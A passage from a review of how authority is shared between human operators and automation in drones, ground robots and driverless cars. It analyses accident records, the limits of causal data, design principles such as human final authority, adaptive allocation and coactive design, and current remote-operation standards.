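One Shadow crashed because of a command meant for another. The automatic landing system had failed on the first aircraft, and the crew sent it a command to stop its engine. The aircraft's antenna was damaged, so it never received the command, which stayed active in the ground station. When the same station took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land, that aircraft received the command, stopped its engine and crashed. Williams counted this as both a procedural error and a display problem, because the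 crew had skipped checklist items and had no clear sign that the command was still pending. As at Nogales, a setting left over from earlier took effect as a command when control was handed over.

Attributing an accident to human error can also hide a problem with the software's authority. In November 2000, a Fire Scout, a Navy unmanned helicopter, was hovering at 500 feet when its crew told it to land. Someone had damaged its antennas during ground handling, and its altimeter read 2 feet. After the helicopter descended 2 feet, its software registered that it was on the ground and shut off the engine. Investigators correctly attributed the accident to human error in handling the antennas, but it matters at least as much to a designer that the helicopter could shut off its own engine based on one false altitude reading.

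On the Predator, the pilot's stick had no effect while the autopilot was on, according to an Air Force analysis that Williams summarises. Switching the autopilot off took about seven seconds because the pilot had to go through four menus. In Mercier and colleagues' terms, the autopilot had a control guarantee for those seven seconds. The analysis also lists other interface problems, including a narrow camera view and poor warnings. Reports on 89% of Predator accidents discussed interface problems of some kind, but that figure does not show how many involved the autopilot.

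Two years later, *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) grouped accidents by issues more closely related to authority: controls that do not match the aircraft's movement, transfers of control between stations, and the automation of flight control. The last two concern who controls the aircraft. The grouping is useful for finding examples, but examples alone cannot establish what share of missions fail for these reasons.

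### The same fleet with different causes

Later counts show how much the result depends on how causes are classified. FlightGlobal reports on a study of Predator crashes by Nullmeyer, Herz and Leonik, two of whom worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory. The three attributed 12 of 15 mishaps from 1997 to 2003 to mechanical causes, and 12 of 15 crashes that cost more than $1 million from 2004 to 2006 to human factors, such as piloting skill and teamwork.

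More reliable equipment could explain some of this apparently complete reversal. But Williams had already linked human factors to 8 of 12 Predator accidents from late 1999 to 2003, and found that at most seven involved aircraft failure or maintenance. If those 12 are among the earlier 15, the later study must have classified at least nine of them as mechanical, so the two analyses probably disagreed about some of the same crashes.

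Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, looked for recurring combinations of errors in 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents from fiscal years 1997 to 2005. They used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which has four levels: what the operator did wrong, the conditions that led to it, supervision, and the wider organisation. Identifying these combinations could be more useful to a designer than a single percentage, because a crew's mistake and a poor console may both contribute to the same accident. The study had no comparison group of uneventful flights.

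A newer review of civil drones, *Identifying Human Factor Causes of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Safety Occurrences* (2025), examined 290 reports in the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's database from May 2008 to December 2019. Human factors were a leading cause in 100 of them (34.5%). Skill-based errors were the most common type, and misjudging depth was a greater problem than in other kinds of aviation.

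Those numbers come from limited records. Investigators had examined only 10 of the 290 occurrences, and the rest were pilots' own reports. One researcher did all the coding, without a second coder to check it, and placed none of the 100 cases under supervision or the wider organisation. Management probably did contribute to some accidents, but pilots probably described what happened in the air and did not know, or did not mention, what had gone wrong earlier.

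The HFACS category closest to authority design is "technological environment", which covers equipment and controls in general and is one of the conditions that can lead an operator into error. It had fewer cases than expected if all the categories were equally common. The low count does not show that drone controls were well designed, because a pilot who pressed the wrong button may report the error as their own mistake rather than a design fault.

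A single accident can also have many causes. The helicopter lost at Ballina had a failed link, a wrong home position and no software check on whether it could reach that position. One coder might record the cause as a lost link, another as a data-entry error and a third as a design fault. When Carrigan and colleagues applied HFACS to the Nogales crash, they looked for different things than the official investigation had, and identified many underlying errors it had not addressed.

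### Conflicts that nobody recorded

Even perfectly coded accident records would leave out the authority conflicts that ended without an accident. The invented figures below describe two fleets, each with 1,000 flights and 14 crashes. In each fleet, five of the crashes followed an authority conflict.

| | Conflicts are rare | Conflicts are common |
|---|---|---|
| Flights with a conflict | 100 | 500 |
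| Crashes among those flights | 5 (5%) | 5 (1%) |
| Flights without a conflict | 900 | 500 |
| Crashes among those flights | 9 (1%) | 9 (1.8%) |

An accident review would find that conflicts preceded 36% of crashes in each fleet. But in one fleet, a flight with a conflict was five times as likely to crash as one without, while in the other it was less likely to crash. To tell the fleets apart, reviewers would need to know how many conflicts had ended safely.

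Differences in flight hours can also distort comparisons of accident counts. If one aircraft has twice as many handover accidents as another but flies ten times as many hours, its accident rate per hour is lower. Even hours may be the wrong measure for handover accidents, because a long flight with one transfer of control gives the crew fewer chances to make a handover mistake than a short flight with four.

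Some researchers have tried to recover the missing incidents by asking pilots. *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (Hobbs, Cardoza and Null, 2021) notes a lack of incident data and uses the "critical incident technique", in which people describe events from their own experience. The challenges it lists include transferring control in flight and relying on automation. Interviews like these can uncover a dangerous handover that a crew caught in time, but they are a poor measure of how often this happens, because people remember dramatic events better than routine ones and may never have noticed some conflicts.

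### Records for ground vehicles

There seems to be no published accident series for military ground robots comparable to these aircraft reviews. The 2010 review by Chen and colleagues covers both ground vehicles and aircraft but draws on experiments about workload, trust and awareness. Robots that get stuck or go the wrong way may cause too little damage to trigger a formal investigation.

California collects data on driverless taxi stoppages as well as crashes, so a failed trip can appear in the figures even if nobody is hurt. Most of Waymo's stoppages during the San Francisco power cut ended with the car driving on by itself, and an aircraft accident review would leave out almost all events of that kind. But investigators cannot identify the cause of a stoppage from a count unless they also have a record of the request the car sent, how long it waited and the answer it received.

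### A crash attributed to the autopilot

Some unmanned aircraft crash for reasons that apparently have little to do with who was in charge. In April 2026, General Atomics lost a YFQ-42A, a prototype unmanned combat aircraft that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. The company's president, David Alexander, attributed the crash to a glitch in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

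This explanation comes from the manufacturer, which did not report a problem with authority. If the autopilot upset the aircraft faster than anyone could respond, a clearer division of control would have made no difference. The remedy would be to fix the autopilot and test it better. Counting every loss of a highly automated aircraft as a failure of authority design would exaggerate how often such failures occur.

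An accident caused by a software fault can also involve an authority problem, though. A fault also brought down the Watchkeepers, but in the second crash the crew had a command that would have saved the aircraft. For the YFQ-42A, investigators would need to establish whether an operator had the means and the time to take over or stop the manoeuvre.

It is also unclear how a coder would classify such a crash. Williams gave the Shadow's automatic landing failures their own category. But he classified as human factors a Global Hawk accident in which a software bug put a taxi speed of 155 knots into the mission plan and the aircraft ran off the runway. With categories this flexible, a rise in software faults could be recorded as a rise in human error.

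### What a causal estimate would need

Armed forces and companies could collect much better data from the vehicles they already operate. Their software could log every change of control, refused command and override, including on missions that ended well. Each entry would record the time, the state of the vehicle, which agent had control and which agent requested it. Analysts could then use the number of handovers and flight hours to calculate the rates that accident reviews lack.

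Researchers would also have to define what counts as an authority conflict before they looked at mission outcomes. Otherwise, they might search harder for a conflict after a crash than after a safe landing. Two people could independently check the same records for conflicts, without knowing which missions had failed, and report how often they agreed.

This would still not show that conflicts cause missions to fail. Conflicts tend to arise when something else is already wrong, such as a low battery or a failed sensor, and those problems can end a mission by themselves. A simple comparison of missions with and without conflicts would therefore overstate how often conflicts cause failure.

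A better test would keep the vehicle and its tasks the same and change the authority rule. *Impact of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Type on Operations* (Tvaryanas and Maupin, 2013) did the reverse, comparing different types of aircraft flown from the same control station in what its authors call a natural experiment. For example, the Predator B's manufacturer changed its equipment to prevent accidental engine shutdowns. If researchers knew how often crews switched consoles before and after the change, they could estimate how many shutdowns it prevented. An operator could also install a new rule on randomly chosen vehicles first and on the rest a few months later.

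Crashes are so rare that such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose a fleet loses five aircraft per 100,000 flight hours and a new authority rule halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level, researchers would need nearly a million flight hours under each rule. Few fleets fly that much without also changing their aircraft, crews and missions.

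Researchers could get an answer sooner by measuring more common outcomes, such as abandoned tasks, near misses and the time taken to settle a conflict. They could also repeat the same emergency in a simulator and randomly assign operators to different authority rules. The operators should not know that a conflict is coming, and each trial should run until the simulated mission succeeds or fails. If the simulated battery had actually run out in the Toulouse study, the researchers could also have measured how many robots got home.

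## Design principles and how they fare against the cases

Designers have to decide who controls what before such large trials can be run, so they work from general principles. Most of these come from research on cockpits and cars, where the person is on board. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, cautions that most of what researchers know about working with automation comes from cockpits. A remote operator sees less than a pilot on board and responds later, so a principle that suits a cockpit may not suit a ground station.

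### Keeping a person in command

The best-known principle is that a human must keep final authority. In the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) starts from the pilot's responsibility for the safety of the flight. US rules give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority to meet it. Billings reasons that to command well, the pilot must be involved in the flight, which requires knowing what the aircraft and its automation are doing. The automation must also be predictable, because a pilot who does not know its normal behaviour cannot tell when it has failed. Billings wants the pilot and the automation to monitor each other, and each to know what the other intends. He includes remotely controlled aircraft, which he thinks still need a pilot to control or manage them.

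Billings keeps people in the system because weather, aircraft and automation all go wrong unpredictably. People can pick out a signal in noise, reason under uncertainty, and apply past experience to new problems. Billings thought computers could do these things only in narrow, well-understood fields. This argument was stronger in 1991 than it is now, but the argument from responsibility does not depend on it.

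An FAA design standard that cites Billings requires automated systems to keep the user in command, because the user is responsible for the task and automation can fail. The agency's proposed Part 108 for delivery drones departs from this principle. It would give flight coordinators, whom the Pilot Institute compares to a pilot in command, only limited access to the aircraft. Billings would presumably object that coordinators might be held responsible for flights they cannot fully control. The FAA could reply that Part 108 shifts much of the responsibility from an individual pilot to the company and its operations supervisor.

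Two of the cases support Billings well. In the Birmingham offices, operators who drove up to a hazard sign had a purpose that the software could not detect, and it should not have taken control of the robot from them. The second Watchkeeper crew could have saved their aircraft by pressing the abort key while its software was treating it as already on the runway. Kanoya is harder to reconcile with Billings, because the MQ-9A was climbing safely under software control until authority went back to a pilot whose throttle was at idle.

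Billings could fairly answer that the Kanoya pilot had authority but lacked the information to use it, and that the principle requires both. But people need time to take information in, and the aircraft stalled four seconds after control returned. Billings concedes that some tasks are so time-critical that people may be unable to do them effectively, and that automation must then do them.

### Letting the machine act when time is short

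Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, builds on that kind of case. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, points out that a car can rescue a driver who has misread the road only as far as its designers have given it the authority. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that whether the human should have final authority depends on the context. (Sheridan is the engineer who helped devise the ten levels of automation.)

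They work through two situations in a car. In one, the vehicle ahead brakes hard and the driver, who is distracted, does nothing. The car's computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. The chance that automatic braking prevents the crash is

P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects that the driver is not braking)

For a warning, this is multiplied by the chance that the driver responds in time. With invented values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7, automatic braking would prevent 94% of these crashes and a warning 66%. Poor sensors do not change the ranking, because the warning relies on the same sensors as well as on the driver.

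False alarms are equally likely whether the computer warns the driver or brakes by itself, but they do more harm when it brakes. A needless warning annoys the driver and erodes trust, while needless braking may get the car hit from behind. The computer can reduce false alarms by observing for longer before it responds. This delay suits automatic braking better than warnings, because a later warning leaves the driver less time to react.

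In the other situation, the driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car, and the computer can intervene in two ways. With "hard protection", the computer ignores the driver's steering for a while. With "soft protection", it makes the wheel stiffer, but the driver can still turn it by pushing harder. Hard protection prevents the most crashes, but when the computer is wrong, it also stops the driver from making a safe lane change.

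Inagaki and colleagues compared warnings with automatic action in a driving simulator, using a computer that never misjudged the traffic or the driver. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, in which the computer blocks a driver's action, although it prevented more accidents than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine take an action they have failed to take, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They note that machines could not be permitted to initiate action if the human always had to be in control, and quote the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances.

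The Kanoya case supports Inagaki's view that software should sometimes act without permission, and it is just as clearly a problem for Billings's view. The pilot could do nothing without the link, and the software applied full power within moments of losing it. The Cruise collision is evidence against letting software act without permission, because the taxi pulled over on its own and dragged a pedestrian whom its software had failed to track.

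Inagaki and Sheridan can answer the Cruise case because their analysis allows for a computer that misreads the situation. They propose letting the human take authority back when the machine is wrong. A driver on board can do this by pushing against a stiff steering wheel, but the safeguard is much weaker for a remote operator, whose command arrives late.

### Weighing a late reply against a wrong action

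Inagaki and Sheridan compare probabilities but do not weigh the harm from each outcome. Including harm gives a usable rule: the machine should act on its own when the expected harm from waiting for a reply exceeds the expected harm from a wrong automatic action.

Suppose a vehicle's sensor reports a hazard. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, and *r* the probability that a real hazard causes a crash while the vehicle waits for its operator. A crash costs *C*, and acting when there is no hazard costs *F*. The machine should act if

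*p* × *r* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

The table uses invented values, with *C* = 100 and *F* = 30.

| Situation | Hazard is real (*p*) | Crash while waiting (*r*) | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good sensor, reply in 1 second | 0.8 | 0.05 | 4 | 6 | Ask |
| Good sensor, reply in 3 seconds | 0.8 | 0.30 | 24 | 6 | Act |
| Poor sensor, reply in 3 seconds | 0.4 | 0.30 | 12 | 18 | Ask |

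Acting becomes better than asking the operator if the reply takes two seconds longer, but asking becomes better again if the sensor is also less reliable. With a three-second reply, the two choices are equally good when half of the reported hazards are real.

A sensor can do well in tests and still fall below that threshold. Suppose it detects 95% of real hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe situations, but only one situation in 1,000 is hazardous. In 1,000 situations it will raise about 10 false alarms and 0.95 true ones, so *p* is about 0.09. A designer who read "95% detection" as *p* = 0.95 would wrongly have the vehicle act without asking the operator.

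The table also assumes that the operator always answers correctly. If the operator in the first row wrongly dismisses one real hazard in ten, and each of those ends in a crash, *r* rises from 0.05 to 0.145. The cost of waiting rises from 4 to 11.6, and the machine should now act. The wrong answer about the Austin school bus shows that operators do make such errors, although that car still had no reason to act without asking, because the cost of waiting there was almost zero.

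Taking a mild action at once while requesting operator input often has a lower expected loss than either of these choices. If slowing down while waiting reduces the crash risk in the third row from 0.30 to 0.10, and a false alarm then causes a loss of only 5, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.10 × 100 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, compared with 12 for waiting at full speed and 18 for a full stop. In the second row, slowing down would have an expected loss of 9, so the vehicle should still act fully.

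The rule is easy to apply to the Fire Scout helicopter, whose software shut off the engine because one altimeter gave a false reading. The software should have waited and checked another instrument, because running the engine for a few more seconds would have done almost no harm if the helicopter had really been on the ground. The rule is harder to apply where conditions can change *p* without anyone noticing. Fog made both of Watchkeeper's laser altimeters wrong at the same time, so a value of *p* based on flights in clear weather would have been badly misleading.

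### Shifting control with workload

Any fixed division of control will be wrong some of the time, since the operator may be idle one minute and overloaded the next. Under adaptive allocation, the division changes with the operator's workload or state. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, summarise the work of a seven-country NATO group that favoured a version of this. They worry that automation is "brittle" because programmers fix its rules early in the design, so it cannot deal with circumstances they did not foresee. They recommend high levels of automation for tasks that need little flexibility, and lower levels for command decisions in changing conditions. They also recommend giving human and machine overlapping abilities, so that either can cover for the other.

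A designer who wants control to follow workload needs a way to measure it. Saget and colleagues propose a simple measure for an operator supervising a dozen drones that guard an airbase. Workload is lowest when the operator has sent no recent commands, higher if they have sent at least one in the last few minutes, higher again after an alarm, and highest after several alarms. When workload is low, the interface would leave more of the communication work to the operator, partly to prevent boredom. During an intrusion, it would do more of that work itself, for example by resolving an ambiguous order without asking. Saget and colleagues did not test the idea. One weakness is that an operator who has sent no commands may be relaxed or may be struggling to understand a fault.

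The controller in Mercier, Tessier and Dehais's *Authority sharing in human-robot systems* (2010) responds to conflicts instead of workload. It keeps a map of the robot's plan, showing which goals depend on which resources. When the operator and the robot both claim the steering wheel, the map shows the conflict and the controller asks the robot's planner for a new plan. It first looks for a plan that keeps the existing goals and leaves authority unchanged. It can also send the operator information, and it changes who has authority only if necessary. This order makes sense because the trouble in Toulouse began with an unexpected change of authority.

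The Birmingham maze gives limited support to adaptive allocation, since software could take over a robot that was standing still while its operator sorted cards. Tessier and Dehais's detector is a problem for adaptive allocation, because just before the battery failed it gave the same red warning for a participant who went on to notice the failure and one who did not.

Supporters can reply that a better system would consider both the operator's state and the mission's, as the later Birmingham switcher did. But a button that only the operator can press is simpler and cannot surprise its user. Nobody has compared the two designs.

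### Calling a play

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed letting the operator choose how much to delegate, while making that choice quicker to carry out. They modelled this on a sports team's playbook. A coach can call a play without telling each player where to run, because the team has already learned the pattern. Similarly, an operator might tell two drones to "search this valley", and software would work out the routes. The operator could add conditions, such as a minimum height, or specify one drone's route in full and leave the other's to the software.

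In their 2007 paper on delegation interfaces, Miller and Parasuraman describe a trade-off between the operator's workload and the machine's unpredictability. The more the machine decides for itself, the less work the operator has, but the more often the machine will do something the operator did not expect. Delegation lets the operator choose how much the machine decides in each task, and an operator who has asked for a behaviour is less likely to be surprised by it.

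Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested the idea in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which one person supervises up to eight robots. People could use plays, direct each robot by waypoints, or do both. The researchers reported in 2005 that this flexibility helped people cope with opponents' unpredictable tactics but somewhat increased their workload. The simulation included no radio delay or broken equipment.

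The 200-robot search at Brigham Young University fits this principle, because supervisors could assign a search area and leave the sweeping to the robots. The Ballina case is harder to reconcile with it, because the helicopter carried out its "home" routine exactly as programmed and headed for a point 1,200 kilometres away.

Defenders of Miller and Parasuraman's approach can fairly answer that Ballina's software left out a central part of it, since a delegation system is supposed to check whether it can carry out an instruction and tell the operator if it cannot. A harder problem is that somebody has to write the plays in advance. When something happens that no play covers, the operator has to fall back on detailed control, which may be slow or, for a Part 108 coordinator, unavailable.

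### Designing around what each side needs

Matthew Johnson and colleagues, in *Coactive Design* (2014), start with a different question from the other principles. Before deciding who should do a task, they ask what the human and the machine will need from each other while one of them does it. The designer breaks the job into small steps. For each step, the designer lists who could perform it, who could help, and what the performer would need from the helper. These needs become requirements for the interface, of three kinds:

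- *observability*: each can see the relevant state of the other;
- *predictability*: each can anticipate what the other will do;
- *directability*: each can influence what the other does.

Johnson and colleagues object to levels of automation because a level describes only how work is divided. When a machine takes over part of a job, the person often needs new information, such as what the machine is attempting and how confident it is, but a higher level suggests that the person can forget about that part. Two vehicles at the same level could therefore be very different to work with. A defender of levels could reply that buyers and regulators need a short label, and that a list of dependencies for every step of a mission would be too long.

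Johnson's team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition used the method for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government competition in which remote operators and humanoid robots, connected by a poor communications link, did jobs such as opening doors and turning valves. The team came second in the 2015 finals. That shows the method can work under pressure, but a competition result isn't enough to tell how much of a team's success is due to its design method and how much to its programmers' skill.

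The method should catch problems like the one behind the drone crash at Poole, where the pilot needed to know that a dead battery had limited the drone's tilt, but neither the screen nor the manual showed this. The San Francisco power cut fits the principle less well, because Waymo's cars had a working way to request help, but not enough help was available.

Coactive design distinguishes required dependence, where one side cannot continue without the other, from opportunistic dependence, where help is useful but optional. A designer who marked confirmation at dark signals as required would have to ask what happens when no one replies. That is a sensible question, but the method does not estimate how many staff a citywide outage would need, so the designer would still have to calculate that with a queueing model.

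### What current standards ask for

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the regulations rely less on pass/fail tests than on how a company manages safety, how it monitors vehicles in service, and its safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The final round of amendments changed the requirements for data recording and for fallback (what happens when automated driving cannot continue).

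Under a proposed amendment to the guidance that goes with the regulations, a vehicle must have a strategy for detecting and responding to instructions from "road safety agents", a term that would cover a police officer directing traffic (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Some vehicles could hand control to a fallback user. The manufacturer could also rely on remote intervention or let the agent drive the car. The last option would give authority to someone who works for neither the company nor the passenger, and it would have suited the San Francisco firefighters who had to move stalled cars.

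Other guidance concentrates on remote staff. *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles* (2025), from BSI, Britain's national standards body, covers people who remotely assist a road vehicle or take over the driving. It says companies should select, train and support them appropriately and give them suitable workstations. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (August 2026) covers how companies train, qualify and assess remote assistants.

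Both documents treat remote operation as a separate job that a driving licence alone does not prepare someone for. Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) support this in their research review, *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*. They argue that companies have been too quick to assume that a remote operator can replace a safety driver in the car. Some business plans have one person supervising more than 30 vehicles. They think delay, divided attention and a poorer sense of the situation make the remote task fundamentally different, so designers and regulators should decide which remote roles to restrict or avoid as well as which to develop.

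More specific rules about controls and displays come from older standards and from the accidents. The FAA design standard, for instance, calls for systems to alert users when automation has failed or degraded, and when they have selected a mode that may be unsafe. An unsafe-mode warning might have shown the Watchkeeper crew what master override would do. The table lists the main practical rules and the evidence for each.

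| Rule | Where it comes from | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Show who is in control, and explain any change | FAA design standard; Toulouse experiment | Tested on a small scale; the Toulouse message worked, but it came with a blank screen and a stopped robot |
| Let a trained operator change the mode at will | Billings; FAA design standard | Tested in the Birmingham maze and offices, with slow robots |
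| Check settings before a handover | NTSB recommendations after Nogales | Accident evidence and judgment; no published trial of a lockout |
| State what an override disables | FAA design standard; Watchkeeper inquiry | Judgment, with strong support from one accident |
| Check that the fallback plan is possible | Ballina | Judgment, though the check is simple arithmetic |
| Select, train and assess remote staff | BSI; SAE International | Mostly judgment about which training works |

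Judgment alone can justify some design rules. A drone should refuse a home position it cannot reach, for example, and no randomised trial is needed to show that. Trials matter more where a remedy could change how people behave. Billings describes two airliner crashes, at Detroit and Dallas, in which the crews apparently did not check their aircraft's configuration before take-off and the automatic warning that should have caught the mistake did not work. Billings suspected that years of reliable warnings had affected how carefully crews checked for themselves. A lockout on mismatched levers could have the same effect on drone crews, so a trial should also include handovers in which the lockout has failed.
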